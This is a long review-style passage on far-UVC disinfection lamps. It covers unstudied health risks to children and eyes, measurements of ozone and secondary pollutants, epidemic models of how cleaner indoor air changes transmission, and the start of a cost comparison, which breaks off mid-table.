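Because the limit is a daily dose, the light could be four times as intense where people stay for two hours as where they stay for eight. Kristensen and colleagues planned their Danish nursing home installation around how long residents usually spend in each room, which let them average 1.27 µW/cm² in some common rooms. Over the 13 hours a day that the lamps operated, this adds up to about 59 mJ/cm². That figure counts light from every direction, and an eye receives only part of it, so a resident who stayed all day may or may not have exceeded the limit. The German commission objects that nobody can track such exposure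 in public places, where a person may pass under several sets of lamps in a day.

### People and tissues that nobody has studied

No group of people has lived under far-UVC for decades, so there are no epidemiological data on cancer, cataracts or other conditions that develop slowly. The exposure limits are also meant for healthy adults, and ICNIRP says they do not protect people who are unusually sensitive to light or who take drugs that increase their sensitivity.

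Children are the largest group missing from these studies. An infant's outer layer of dead skin cells is about 30% thinner than an adult's, and the cornea is thinner than an adult's until about age four. The difference in skin may not matter much, since 7 micrometers of dead cells should still stop nearly all of the light, but the effect on eyes is harder to judge. The lack of data is a problem because schools and day-care centers are among the obvious places to install lamps.

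There is also little evidence about damaged skin, though what exists is somewhat reassuring. In infected wounds on mice, 254-nanometer light damaged the DNA of cells and 222-nanometer light did not, perhaps because protein-rich fluid absorbed it. Buonanno and colleagues mention a small group of patients with photosensitivity whose skin showed no visible change at up to 23 mJ/cm². No comparable study has tested people with corneal disease. Far-UVC might also inactivate enzymes in tears that help protect the eye from infection.

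Far-UVC also kills bacteria that normally live on skin. In the Japanese volunteers, 500 mJ/cm² cut the average number of bacterial colonies in skin swabs from 7.2 to 0.05 within five minutes, though the average had risen to 0.8 by half an hour. A day's exposure at the international limit delivers a far smaller dose, but 36 mJ/cm² was enough to eliminate all the bacterial species in one laboratory test. Lamps could plausibly reduce the bacteria on faces and hands every working day. Bacteria in hair follicles and skin furrows would probably survive and recolonize the surface, but nobody has checked what happens over months.

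### Whether to wait

The German commission concluded in 2023 that the data could not rule out health risks to the public. It called for legal rules on open far-UVC lamps in public places, with protection at least as strict as the international limit. It argued mainly that any new exposure to radiation should do more good than harm, and it doubted that far-UVC met this standard because ultraviolet lamps inside closed units can clean air without exposing anyone.

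The commission also distrusts much of the research. By its count, authors declared conflicts of interest in 5 of 11 skin studies and in every eye study. That count does not include the 66-week mouse study, although it came from Columbia, which licenses far-UVC technology. These conflicts are a good reason for independent groups to repeat the work, especially on eyes.

*On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection* (Udovicic, Sperfeld and colleagues, 2026) reviewed newer studies and reached much the same conclusion as the commission's report. Its authors helped write that report, so the review is not really independent.

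Supporters of far-UVC reply that waiting will also lead to deaths if the lamps prevent infections. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the evidence for skin safety within current limits "pretty robust". Its author thinks it is more useful to ask how high the dose can reasonably go, and expects the limit to depend on harm to the eyes, or possibly on the ozone that the lamps produce. Requiring epidemiological data before widespread use is also circular, because nobody can collect it until many people have spent years under the lamps.

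The harm from delaying far-UVC depends on how much protection it adds to filters and upper-room lamps. In a room where those work well, waiting does little harm, unless far-UVC proves able to block close-range transmission too. In a severe pandemic, few people would refuse a higher dose for a few months because of an unproven risk to their corneas, which is a good reason to find out now what dose eyes can tolerate.

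The evidence already seems good enough to justify installing lamps where healthy adults would be exposed at the international limit, and monitoring those adults. It is much weaker for young children and for anyone whose eyes would be exposed near the American limit for years.

Early installations will fill these gaps only if someone collects usable data. In Denmark, about 165 frail, elderly people lived with far-UVC for up to six months. Kristensen and colleagues gave out a questionnaire about harms but left the answers out of their results because the data were too poor.

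## Measurements of ozone and other pollutants from far-UVC

Far-UVC lamps turn some of the oxygen in a room into ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals indoors. Researchers long treated the amount as negligible. In their 2018 virus experiments, Welch and colleagues measured less than 5 parts per billion (ppb) from their lamps, and noted only that it was too little to have inactivated the virus. In 2023 chemists measured the gas more carefully and found about ten times as much as earlier reports had suggested. The amounts are still small in most rooms, but researchers disagree about whether they matter when people breathe them for years.

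### How the light makes ozone

Light with a wavelength below 242 nanometers has enough energy to split an oxygen molecule into two atoms, each of which then joins an intact oxygen molecule to form ozone. Oxygen absorbs 222-nanometer light only weakly, but it makes up a fifth of the air, and no optical filter can stop the reaction without also blocking the germicidal light.

Unfiltered lamps also emit a faint band around 190 nanometers, which oxygen absorbs about 100 times more strongly than the main 222-nanometer light. A filter can block these shorter wavelengths. *Significant Production of Ozone from Germicidal UV Lights at 222 nm* (Peng, Day and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the filter from a common type of lamp raised its ozone output from 21 to 100 ppb per hour.

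Researchers tested eight lamps from five manufacturers in a 21-cubic-meter Teflon chamber. With its filter on, a common lamp produced about 22 ppb of ozone per hour, or 736 micrograms per hour, almost exactly the theoretical rate. Small portable lamps produced about 2 ppb per hour. One prototype gave off a third as much light as the common lamp but made more ozone, apparently because of an electrical discharge inside its housing. The manufacturer said its commercial units did not have this fault.

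Holger Claus, who works for the lamp maker Ushio, estimated in an earlier review that a 12-watt lamp would need 267 hours to add 4.5 ppb of ozone to a 30-cubic-meter room. At the rate Peng and colleagues measured, their chamber would have gained that much in about 12 minutes. Peng and colleagues suspect that most earlier tests used small boxes, where the light soon hits a wall and the walls absorb much of the ozone. Some may also have used cheap sensors, which Peng's team tried and found useless for this purpose.

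A second group confirmed the higher figures. In *Ozone Generation from a Germicidal Ultraviolet Lamp*, Link, Shore and colleagues (2023) predicted the ozone in an almost airtight steel chamber from the strength of the light, and their prediction was within 20% of what they measured. The ozone passed 50 ppb after four hours.

### Measurements in rooms

Ozone does not build up like this in an ordinary room, because ventilation carries it away and it reacts with walls, carpets and people. Peng and colleagues also ran one lamp in a small university office with its vents taped over. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in a conference room at Columbia University. *Do far ultraviolet-C light technologies increase ozone concentrations* (Memic, Kaple and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in unoccupied rooms at a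 veterans' hospital in Cleveland.

| Room | Air changes per hour | Lamps | Rise in ozone (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 33 m³ | 0.6–1.0 | One | About 6.5 |
| Conference room, 42 m³ | 1.3 | One small fixture | About 3, described as not significant |
| Conference room, 42 m³ | 1.3 | Four stronger fixtures | About 10 |
| Hospital room, 32 m³ | Unventilated | Three devices, tested separately | 0 to 12 |
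| Hospital room, 125 m³ | 8 | Two devices with six lamp modules | No significant rise |

The single-fixture result in the conference room is hard to interpret. Hosseini Narouei and colleagues found that the room had 3.4 ppb less ozone than the lounge next door before they turned the lamp on, and only 0.6 ppb less afterward. This apparent rise of 2.7 ppb is larger than expected, because the four fixtures gave off about 14 times as much light and added only 9.5 ppb, so one small fixture should have added less than 1 ppb. The readings probably drifted by a couple of ppb for other reasons, in which case this kind of test can't distinguish a weak lamp that adds 1 ppb from one that adds 3 ppb.

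In the well-ventilated hospital room, outdoor ozone could also easily have hidden a few ppb from the lamps, since outdoor levels in Cleveland varied a lot from day to day and sometimes exceeded 50 ppb. The room was four times as large as the unventilated one. One of the researchers has received funding from Ushio.

Data from occupied buildings are scarce. Kristensen and colleagues took preliminary measurements in Danish nursing homes and found ozone below their monitor's detection limit, which they did not state. The lamps in residents' bedrooms averaged 0.93 microwatts per square centimeter, which should add roughly 3 to 7 ppb of ozone at half an air change per hour. A basic monitor might miss that. Kristensen and colleagues were concerned enough to carry out a fuller study with residents present, but they do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

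### Lamp ozone and outdoor ozone

The office measurements are enough for a simple estimate of what a lamp does in other rooms. Ozone builds up until losses match production, as pathogens do in the steady-state formula:

added ozone = production rate ÷ (ventilation rate + surface loss rate)

In the office, the lamp produced 8.6 ppb of ozone per hour, and surfaces removed ozone at an average rate of 0.78 per hour. With 0.8 air changes per hour, the formula gives 8.6 ÷ (0.8 + 0.78), or 5.4 ppb, reasonably close to the 6.5 ppb that Peng and colleagues measured.

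Ventilation also brings in ozone from outdoors, where 40 ppb is typical. The table uses the same surface loss rate for a poorly ventilated room and a well-ventilated one. The first lamp row uses the production rate from the office, where far-UVC intensity averaged about 0.86 microwatts per square centimeter, close to the international exposure limit. The second lamp row scales that rate up to the American exposure limit for eyes.

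| Source of ozone | 0.5 air changes per hour | 6 air changes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air at 40 ppb | 16 ppb | 35 ppb |
| Lamps averaging 0.86 µW/cm² | 7 ppb | 1 ppb |
| Lamps averaging 5.6 µW/cm² | 44 ppb | 8 ppb |

At the lower light level, ozone in both rooms stays well below the maximum of 50 to 100 ppb that health agencies recommend. The well-ventilated room has more ozone in total, nearly all of it from outdoors. At the higher light level, ozone in the poorly ventilated room reaches 60 ppb, more than in the air outside. Few installations would reach that light level, since Peng and colleagues report that rooms complying with the American eye limit typically average only 0.3 to 1.5 microwatts.

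The amount of ozone produced for a given amount of disinfection depends on k, the microbe's susceptibility to the light. Most of the lamps Peng and colleagues tested produced about 10 ppb of ozone per hour for each microwatt per square centimeter. With the low k of 1.06 for the COVID-19 virus, adding 10 eACH would therefore produce 26 ppb per hour, enough to add 20 ppb in the poorly ventilated room. With a k of 12.4, the highest bench figure for a coronavirus, the same 10 eACH would add less than 2 ppb. If bench tests underestimate how well the light works in real rooms, installers could use dimmer lamps and avoid most of the ozone problem.

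### What the ozone turns into

Ozone reacts readily with limonene, the citrus scent in many cleaning products, and with similar vapors. The reaction breaks the molecules up and adds oxygen to the pieces. Some of the resulting compounds, such as formaldehyde, remain gases. Others evaporate so poorly that they condense into fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs.

The reaction also releases hydroxyl radicals, which attack a much wider range of chemicals than ozone does. The lamps produce more of these radicals by splitting ozone into fragments, one of which can react with water vapor to form them. *Indoor Air Quality Implications of Germicidal 222 nm Light* (Barber, Goss and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with hexanal, a vapor that reacts with hydroxyl but not with ozone. Hexanal disappeared under the lamp, but not when the lamp was off and a generator supplied the same amount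 of ozone.

In the same chamber, they added 100 ppb of limonene, a level that can occur just after someone has cleaned a room. This produced about 400 micrograms of particles per cubic meter, comparable to heavy smog. But the light averaged 45 microwatts per square centimeter, eight times the American limit for eye exposure. Barber and colleagues estimate that a few micrograms per cubic meter might form in realistic rooms, which is still significant because the World Health Organization's guideline for fine particles is an annual average of 5.

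Strong far-UVC also seems to create particles in a way that ozone alone does not explain. Goss and Kroll (2024), in *Organic aerosol formation from 222 nm germicidal light*, filled a chamber with filtered outdoor air and alternated between the lamp and a generator that produced the same amount of ozone. New particles formed every time the lamp came on, up to 35,000 per cubic centimeter, and hardly any formed with the generator. This experiment also used 45 microwatts, and the effect may be much weaker at ordinary levels. In the Columbia conference room, one fixture had no detectable effect on the number of particles. Four fixtures raised it by 16%, but that figure comes from a single run and could be due to chance.

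Real rooms contain far more chemicals than a test chamber, so researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, tested a lamp in a working restroom with plenty of fragrance in the air. According to Goss and Kroll, ozone rose by about 5 ppb, and particles formed and grew there too.

Most indoor ozone reacts with surfaces before it reacts with any vapor, and human skin is one of the most reactive surfaces. Carter, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry*, simulated a classroom with 20 ten-year-olds and a teacher. Under their strongest lamps, which averaged 5 microwatts, ozone rose by only 7.9 ppb at half an air change per hour. In an empty room, ozone levels were about three times as high. Ozone reacted with oils on the children's skin, which removed it from the air but produced nonanal, decanal and other compounds, some of which may be harmful.

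A low ozone reading in a full classroom is therefore less reassuring than it looks, but the health risk is unclear because toxicologists know little about many of the reaction products. One they know more about is acrolein, a strong irritant that can form when ozone reacts with wood. For an empty, almost unventilated classroom with the strongest lamps, the model gave 0.43 ppb of acrolein, which is above a CDC limit for long-term exposure. Three of the simulations with the class present also showed an increase in acrolein, of between 0.09 and 0.14 ppb.

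### Ways to reduce the pollution

Ventilation removes the reaction products as well as the ozone. Carter and colleagues added up the lamps' effect on ozone and 14 other pollutants or groups of pollutants. With the strongest far-UVC lamps in the occupied classroom, the total was 11.2 ppb at 0.125 air changes per hour, 8.7 ppb at 0.5 and 5.5 ppb at 2. Carter and colleagues, like Barber and colleagues, warn against ventilating less because lamps are in use. But lamps add most to the removal of pathogens in badly ventilated rooms.

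Activated carbon is another way to remove ozone, which ordinary particle filters do not catch, and many purifiers contain both kinds of filter. In one chamber test with a far-UVC lamp running, a purifier with carbon and HEPA filters and a separate cleaner with an ozone-destroying catalyst each removed a wide range of pollutants. If a carbon filter removed ozone from the poorly ventilated example room at a rate of 4 per hour, ozone from the lamp and outdoor air would total about 5 ppb, compared with 22 ppb with the lamp but no carbon, and 16 ppb with neither. The purifier would therefore remove more ozone than the lamp adds. But it would also bring the fan noise and filter changes that lamps are supposed to avoid, and a HEPA purifier removes pathogens from the air even without a lamp.

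Avoiding scented cleaning products would also help, as would using the weakest lamps that do the job.

Filters make no ozone. Conventional 254-nanometer light cannot split oxygen, so it makes almost none, but it splits ozone already in the room, which produces hydroxyl radicals. In the simulated classroom at half an air change per hour, the strongest 254-nanometer lamps raised hydroxyl by 64%, and they raised formaldehyde more than the far-UVC lamps did. Across all the occupied simulations, though, the pollutant total was about 14 times higher with far-UVC than with 254-nanometer light.

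### Pollution against infections

Judging whether a far-UVC lamp does more good than harm requires a common scale for the pollution it creates and the infections it prevents. Carter et al. and Barber et al. both call for this comparison but do not attempt it. Founders Pledge's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction* (2023) lists indoor pollution as a key uncertainty that could make far-UVC less cost-effective.

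The modeling study *Is there an optimal wavelength for germicidal ultraviolet air disinfection?* (2025) estimates that, at the same fluence rate, the health risk from pollution is at least 20 times larger at wavelengths below 245 nanometers than above. This is a reasonable comparison per unit of disinfection, since 222 and 254 nanometers seem about equally effective against airborne viruses at the same dose. But it exaggerates the difference between typical rooms, because upper-room systems, which use 254 nanometers, use more light than far-UVC systems. If an upper-room system averages 8 microwatts across the room and a far-UVC system 0.8, the far-UVC room has about twice the pollution risk, though it gets only a tenth of the disinfection.

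A ratio between two lamps does not show whether either does more good than harm. Suppose, for illustration, that breathing an extra 10 ppb of ozone all year raises a person's risk of death by 2%. An office lamp that adds 3 ppb for 2,000 working hours a year raises a worker's average exposure over the year by 0.7 ppb, and the risk of death by about 0.14%. If airborne infections cause 2% of deaths among the same workers, the lamp has to prevent about 7% of those deaths to offset the risk from its ozone. None of the infection trials so far could have reliably detected an effect that small.

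That calculation leaves out fine particles, which Peng and colleagues think could cause many times as many deaths as the ozone. If particles made the total harm five times as large, the lamp would have to prevent about a third of deaths from airborne infections to offset it. However, estimates of deaths from ozone come mostly from outdoor air, where ozone is mixed with traffic fumes and other pollution, so they may overstate the effect of a few ppb from a lamp. Counting illness as well as death would probably favor the lamp, because colds and flu are so common.

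Far-UVC in a badly ventilated office could plausibly do net good or net harm in an ordinary winter, but in a pandemic with a high death rate, a few ppb of ozone would hardly matter. Leaving the lamps off until such a pandemic would avoid nearly all of the pollution, but the lamps would no longer be a passive defense.

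## Models of how clean air changes an epidemic

Estimates of how clean air would change an epidemic come from models, because no one has cleaned the air of a whole community. The Pleasantville trial, which covered one village, came closest. The models calculate one person's risk in one room, then add assumptions about where people catch infections.

### One person in one room

Most of the models start from the Wells–Riley equation, which dates from a 1978 analysis of a measles outbreak at a New York school. *Virus Transmission Risk in Urban Rail Systems* (2020) gives it in this form:

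infection risk = 1 − e^(−I × q × p × t ÷ Q)

- I is the number of infectious people in the room.
- q is the number of quanta each of them emits per hour. One quantum is the dose that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it.
- p is the volume of air a person breathes, in cubic meters per hour.
- t is the time spent in the room, in hours.
- Q is the supply of clean air in cubic meters per hour, or the room's volume multiplied by its total air changes, including eACH from filters and lamps.

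The table applies the equation to someone who breathes 0.5 cubic meters of air an hour and spends eight hours in the 75-cubic-meter example room with one infectious person. The room gets 1.5 air changes per hour before anyone installs a device.

| Quanta emitted per hour | No device | 4 eACH added | 20 eACH added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 97% | 62% | 22% |
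| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The same purifier prevents nearly three-quarters of infections in the first row and almost none in the last. But q is also the number researchers know least about. They usually calculate it backward from outbreaks. *Predictive and retrospective modelling of airborne infection risk using monitored carbon dioxide* (2020) warns that the published values are very uncertain and vary with the disease, the activity and the person.

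More elaborate models give a smaller benefit than the plain equation. *Comparative assessment of airborne infection risk tools in enclosed spaces* tested several online calculators by raising ventilation from 0.5 to 5 air changes per hour. At low doses, the plain equation predicts a 90% fall in risk, but the calculators gave falls of 43% to 81%, mostly between 50% and 62%. The most likely reasons are that the calculators also account for virus that settles or dies, and for the time the air in a room takes to reach a steady state.

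### From rooms to a population

Wells–Riley describes a person in a room and, as *On modeling airborne infection risk* (2023) points out, takes no account of the size of the population. An epidemic depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects. If R0 is its value before anyone is immune or takes precautions, then

R = R0 × (1 − share of transmission in treated rooms × reduction there)

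Suppose a virus has an R0 of 3 and devices prevent 80% of transmission in the rooms that have them. If those rooms account for 60% of all transmission, R falls to 3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or 1.56, and the epidemic keeps growing. If they account for 90%, R falls to 0.84 and the epidemic dies out.

To get R below 1, the overall cut has to exceed 1 − 1/R0:

| R0 | Overall cut needed | Coverage needed if devices prevent 80% |
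|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (typical seasonal influenza) | 23% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 (measles-like) | 95% | Impossible |

For a measles-like virus, treating every place where people infect one another, including homes, would still leave R at 4. A 95% cut would take about 28 added eACH in every room that starts with 1.5, compared with 6 for an 80% cut. Even that assumes all transmission happens through shared air and at low doses.

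### Published estimates

In May 2023, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimated that ideal use of ventilation, filters and germicidal light in public buildings would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. They assumed that 95% of transmission happens indoors, that 80% happens in public spaces and that the equipment prevents 90% of it there, and multiplied the three figures.

A 68% cut in transmission would bring an R0 of 20 down to about 6. The researchers wanted a 98% cut, which would bring it to 0.4, and they called their program about a third of the effort required. They measured effort on a logarithmic scale because the effects of separate measures multiply. The program leaves 32% of transmission and the goal is to leave 2%, so its share of the effort is ln(0.32) ÷ ln(0.02), or 29%. Reaching the goal would take about three and a half programs of this strength, each acting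 on the transmission the others had left. A second program of air cleaning in the same buildings would not achieve the same cut, because most of the remaining transmission would be in homes. The calculation only works if the other measures, such as better masks, reduce transmission in places where the air isn't being cleaned.

The weakest input is the 80% for public spaces. It comes from early COVID-19 estimates that about 10% of cases caused 80% of new infections. Those estimates describe how unevenly people spread the virus and give little information about where they spread it. The researchers acknowledged that they had nothing better.

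After expert reviewers criticized the report, Rethink Priorities and 1Day Sooner replaced the 68% with a range of 30% to 75% and a median of 52.5%. By the threshold formula, a 30% cut would stop a virus with an R0 of up to 1.4, a 52.5% cut would stop one with an R0 of up to 2.1, and a 75% cut would stop one with an R0 of up to 4. Founders Pledge also gives 30% to 75%, but it took the range from the revised report, so its figure isn't independent evidence. Founders Pledge adds that the estimate seems to compare ideal equipment with no air-quality measures. Since buildings already have some ventilation, the gain over today's conditions would be smaller.

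MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report*, by infectious disease modelers at Imperial College London, describes a more detailed model. It simulates individuals who move between homes, schools, workplaces and leisure venues, with far-UVC in all of these types of place except homes. The table shows the effect of treating 10% of the non-residential floor space with lamps that prevent 80% of transmission in the treated space. "Targeted" means that the lamps go to the riskiest places, based on ventilation data.

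| Change from having no lamps | Influenza-like (R0 of 1.5) | COVID-like (R0 of 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total infections, random placement | −7% | −2% |
| Total infections, targeted | −13% | −3% |
| Height of the peak, random placement | −14% | −7% |
| Height of the peak, targeted | −29% | −11% |

With lamps in the riskiest 60% of the space, the influenza-like epidemic never took off. The COVID-like epidemic still took off with lamps in 80% of the space, but its peak was up to 60% lower. If a third of infections happen at home, the coverage formula gives similar results, with an R of about 1.0 in the first case, before counting the benefit of targeting the riskiest spaces, and 1.4 in the second. However, the modelers assumed that the lamps were 80% effective. Upper-room lamps have prevented about 80% of tuberculosis infections among guinea pigs breathing hospital air, but no randomized trial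 of lamps in people has found an effect that large.

Two recent peer-reviewed models cover particular buildings. *Covid-19 in hospitals* simulates the staff, patients and visitors of a hospital. When nobody wore a mask, raising ventilation from 4 air changes per hour to 12 cut the infections caught there by a third, from 1,093 to 728. The paper calls the effect important but "not highly decisive". When everyone wore N95 respirators, there were only two or three infections at any ventilation rate. *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) models restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany, and counts the infections that lamps would prevent during pandemic waves of four or eight weeks. Fixing the length of the wave is reasonable for valuing a lamp, but it means the model can't show whether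 enough lamps would shorten the wave or stop it.

Some older models predicted larger effects. In one that 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities describe, up to 12 air changes per hour lowered the effective reproduction number of a virus with an R0 of about 10 to below 1. But that model did not simulate people moving between different kinds of places, so it could not represent someone being infected at home by a spouse.

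### Home, close range and changed behavior

The example in which R fell to 0.84 needs several things to go right at once. This table changes its assumptions, keeping R0 at 3:

| Change to the example | Overall cut in transmission | R |
|---|---|---|
| None (90% coverage, 80% reduction) | 72% | 0.84 |
| People have 20% more contacts | 66% | 1.01 |
| Treated rooms account for only 60% of transmission | 48% | 1.56 |
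| Half of the transmission in treated rooms is at close range | 36% | 1.92 |
| Both of the previous two | 24% | 2.28 |

The close-range rows assume that the devices do nothing for someone standing in the infected person's breath. Sear (2024), in *Estimating the population-level effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, cites measurements suggesting that when two people face each other less than a meter apart, up to a tenth of the air one inhales may have just left the other's mouth. In a large, well-ventilated room, an infected person's breath makes up much less than 1% of what everyone else inhales. Nobody has good figures for how transmission divides between close range and shared air, and the split surely differs between diseases. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that 40% to 80% of influenza transmission is airborne, including airborne infection at close range.

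The 68% estimate also assumes that people don't change their behavior in response to cleaner air. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people seemed to take more care when cases rose and less when they fell. If they did the same in a city with clean air, part of the benefit would be more dinners and concerts rather than fewer infections, and R wouldn't measure that part. This response matters less early in an outbreak, before anyone knows there is a reason to be careful.

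### A few people shed most of the virus

The coverage formula treats every infected person as average, but influenza patients differ widely in how much infectious virus they expel. In *Controlled human influenza infection reveals heterogeneous expulsion of infectious virus into air*, Vargas-Maldonado, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied deliberately infected volunteers. The volunteers spoke, coughed and sneezed into a tunnel about a meter long, where the particles settled directly onto living cells. This method avoids much of the loss of live virus that occurs in ordinary samplers.

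According to Emory University's *New research led by Emory reveals major person-to-person differences* (2026), some volunteers released little or no detectable live virus, while the amounts released by others varied more than a thousandfold. Coughs and sneezes generally carried more virus than speech, but the amount depended more on the person than on the activity. The heaviest emitters tended to feel the sickest, so sick leave might keep some of them out of offices and schools.

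Large differences of this kind make air cleaning less effective on average. Suppose that nine out of ten infected people emit 1 quantum an hour and the tenth emits 100. In the example room, adding 4 eACH cuts the dose by 73% whichever of them is present, but the average risk of infection falls by only 45%, from 13% to 7%. The heavy emitter causes most of the infections, and most people who share the room with that person still inhale enough virus to be infected. In a concert hall the doses would be smaller, so cleaner air would prevent a larger share of the infections caused by the same person.

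Sear estimated the size of this effect from Britain's COVID-19 app, which recorded 7 million contacts and 240,000 positive tests. If every contact carried a similar risk per minute, doubling a short contact's length should nearly double the chance of infection. In the data, the chance rose roughly with the square root of time (an exponent of 0.47). Sear's explanation is that the risk per minute varies enormously, so the most dangerous contacts lead to infection early and the extra time adds mostly safe ones. Cutting the dose should then work like shortening the contact:

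share of transmission remaining = (share of dose remaining)^0.47

By this rule, doubling a room's air change rate prevents only about 30% of transmission. An 80% cut in dose prevents 53%, which would put R at 1.57 in the example instead of 0.84. Preventing 80% of transmission would take a 97% cut in dose, or roughly 45 added eACH instead of the 6 that had seemed enough.

Sear calls the estimate highly approximate, and it could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that a measure reduces the risk of every contact by the same factor. That is reasonable for masks, but air cleaning has little effect on close conversations, which are probably among the most dangerous contacts. On the other hand, long contacts may differ from short ones in other ways. Many are with family members who are asleep or in the next room, which would flatten the curve even if clean air works well. Either way, simple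 models often treat an 80% cut in airborne virus as an 80% cut in R, which is risky.

### Influenza donors who infected nobody

A direct experiment could replace some of these guesses. Lai, Sobhani and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)*, brought five people who had recently caught influenza and 11 healthy volunteers to a quarantine hotel in Baltimore. In 23 sessions of about two to four hours, they played cards, danced, did yoga and passed around a marker pen in a sealed room with only 0.25 to 0.5 air changes per hour. In one group, exhaled carbon dioxide reached 5,300 parts per million, more than 12 times the outdoor level. None of the healthy volunteers caught influenza.

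Lai and colleagues suggest three reasons. The donors rarely coughed and shed little virus, and only one of 16 breath samples contained live virus. The healthy volunteers were 36 years old on average and may have had some immunity from past infections. The fans that controlled the temperature and humidity mixed the air so fast that they broke up the plumes of breath between people.

The first reason alone may explain the result. On the day with the highest measured concentration, each volunteer inhaled about 750 copies of the virus's RNA. Lai and colleagues cite an estimate that one quantum of influenza is at least 140,000 copies. The Wells–Riley equation therefore gives each person a risk of about 0.5% that day, and an expected 0.04 infections among the eight people present. The estimate of the quantum rests on a single infection in an earlier trial and could be far off, but it is not surprising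 that nobody was infected.

*Minimal transmission in an influenza A (H3N2) human challenge-transmission model* describes the earlier trial, which exposed 75 people to deliberately infected donors over four days. Only one person (1.3%) caught influenza, although the researchers had expected 16% based on a pilot study. The main difference was that the trial's building had mechanical ventilation and the pilot's did not, which suggested that cleaner air had reduced transmission. EMIT-2 weakens that interpretation because the virus also failed to spread there, in a room that almost nobody would call well ventilated.

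If the third reason is right, air cleaning would be less useful against influenza. Lai and colleagues think an average influenza patient may infect others mainly through long face-to-face contact, while a rare few emit 100 to 1,000 quanta an hour and can infect people quickly across a room. Clean air does little to prevent infection during face-to-face contact, and the example room would need far more than 4 eACH against someone who emits 1,000 quanta an hour. But the trial can't show which of the three reasons is right, and a virus that spreads faster than seasonal influenza may behave differently.

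### Stopping, slowing and saving lives

Advocates often say that clean air could "prevent" a pandemic, which can mean stopping an outbreak, delaying it until vaccines and masks arrive, or reducing the number of deaths. The table shows all three outcomes for the values of R in the earlier examples. It assumes that each round of infection takes five days and that people take no other measures against the disease.

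| R | From 100 infections to 1 million | From 10,000 infections to 1 million | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 days | 21 days | 94% |
| 2.28 | 56 days | 28 days | 86% |
| 1.56 | 104 days | 52 days | 62% |
| 0.84 | Never (about 600 in total) | Never (about 62,500 in total) | Very few |

Stopping the outbreak requires R below 1, and an R not far above 1 still produces a very large epidemic. At an R of 1.56, clean air has prevented nearly half of all transmission, yet 62% of people still become infected. Deaths would fall by about a third, or by more if a lower peak kept hospitals from running out of beds. That would be a major achievement against a disease that kills 1% of those infected, but a disease that kills half of them would still be a catastrophe unless another defense arrived in time.

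The delay may therefore matter more than the smaller final size. Cutting R from 3 to 1.56 adds 62 days to the time infections take to grow from 100 to a million, which is more than half of the 100 days in which governments hope to develop a vaccine. But work on a vaccine starts only when someone notices the disease. If that happens at 10,000 infections, half of the extra time has passed, and the useful delay is 31 days. With lamps in only a tenth of buildings, it would be shorter still. In the MRC-IDE model, this coverage delayed the peak of the COVID-like epidemic by five to eight days.

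Masks could be deployed in the extra time sooner than vaccines could. *The four pillars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if everyone wore masks that let through only 1% of particles, the masks would filter the air on the way out and again on the way in. This would cut the dose 10,000-fold. Under Sear's rule, transmission would fall about 76-fold, enough to stop even measles, if people wore the masks wherever they could infect one another.

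### Release in many places at once

None of these published models appears to simulate a deliberate release in many places, but the formulas show what would change. Starting with 10,000 infections instead of 100 doesn't alter R. If clean air keeps R at 0.84 everywhere, each initial infection leads to about six in total, and the outbreak dies out wherever it began. If R stays above 1, the larger start halves the delay, as the table shows. A larger start also reduces the role of chance. When a few people do most of the spreading, a single imported case often infects nobody, but 10,000 initial cases will include many heavy emitters.

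A national average reduction in transmission is also less informative when an attacker can choose where an epidemic starts. If a country cleans the air thoroughly in half of its cities and not at all in the rest, its average transmission falls considerably, but an epidemic would still spread through the untreated cities as fast as before.

The models suggest that clean air would reduce deaths from a release like this and somewhat delay the outbreak. Clean air alone would stop the outbreak only if R0 is below about 2 and the equipment is installed nearly everywhere people gather. Most of the pathogens that worry biosecurity researchers have a higher R0.

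In the models, the case for clean air is stronger when it is combined with other measures. Sear estimates that surgical masks on the whole population would cut transmission by about 60%, which would lower an R0 of 3 only to 1.2. Adding air cleaning that removes 80% of the dose in rooms responsible for 60% of transmission would lower it to about 0.8, even under Sear's pessimistic rule. The two measures together might therefore stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone, but only if people also wore the masks at home.

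## What installation costs

In the models, clean air stops an epidemic only if the equipment is in nearly every place where people gather, so the price per room matters a lot. The most useful price comparison comes from an exchange between two bloggers in April 2026. Damon Binder argued that far-UVC and filtration are close substitutes, since an air change is worth the same whichever device provides it, and that filtration is cheaper. Jeff Kaufman replied in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026) that Binder had overlooked a much cheaper lamp, that purifiers are too noisy to run at full speed, and that far-UVC works far better in large rooms.

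### The price of one air change

Both writers divide a device's five-year cost by the eACH it adds. Kaufman assumes 11,000 hours of use, or about eight and a half hours every working day. His room is 30 square meters with a 2.5-meter ceiling, which gives it the same volume as the example room, 75 cubic meters.

Binder's cost estimate used a $2,500 lamp. Kaufman used the Aerolamp, which costs $500 and is slightly more powerful. According to Illuminate, a program that simulates ultraviolet light in rooms, a new Aerolamp adds 11.6 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). The lamp dims to about 70% of its original output over 11,000 hours of use, so it adds an average of 9.8 eACH over that period.

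| Cost over five years | Aerolamp on a shelf | Aerolamp wired in by an electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $500 | $500 |
| Electricity | $16.50 | $16.50 |
| Replacement parts | None | None |
| Labor | None | About $500 |
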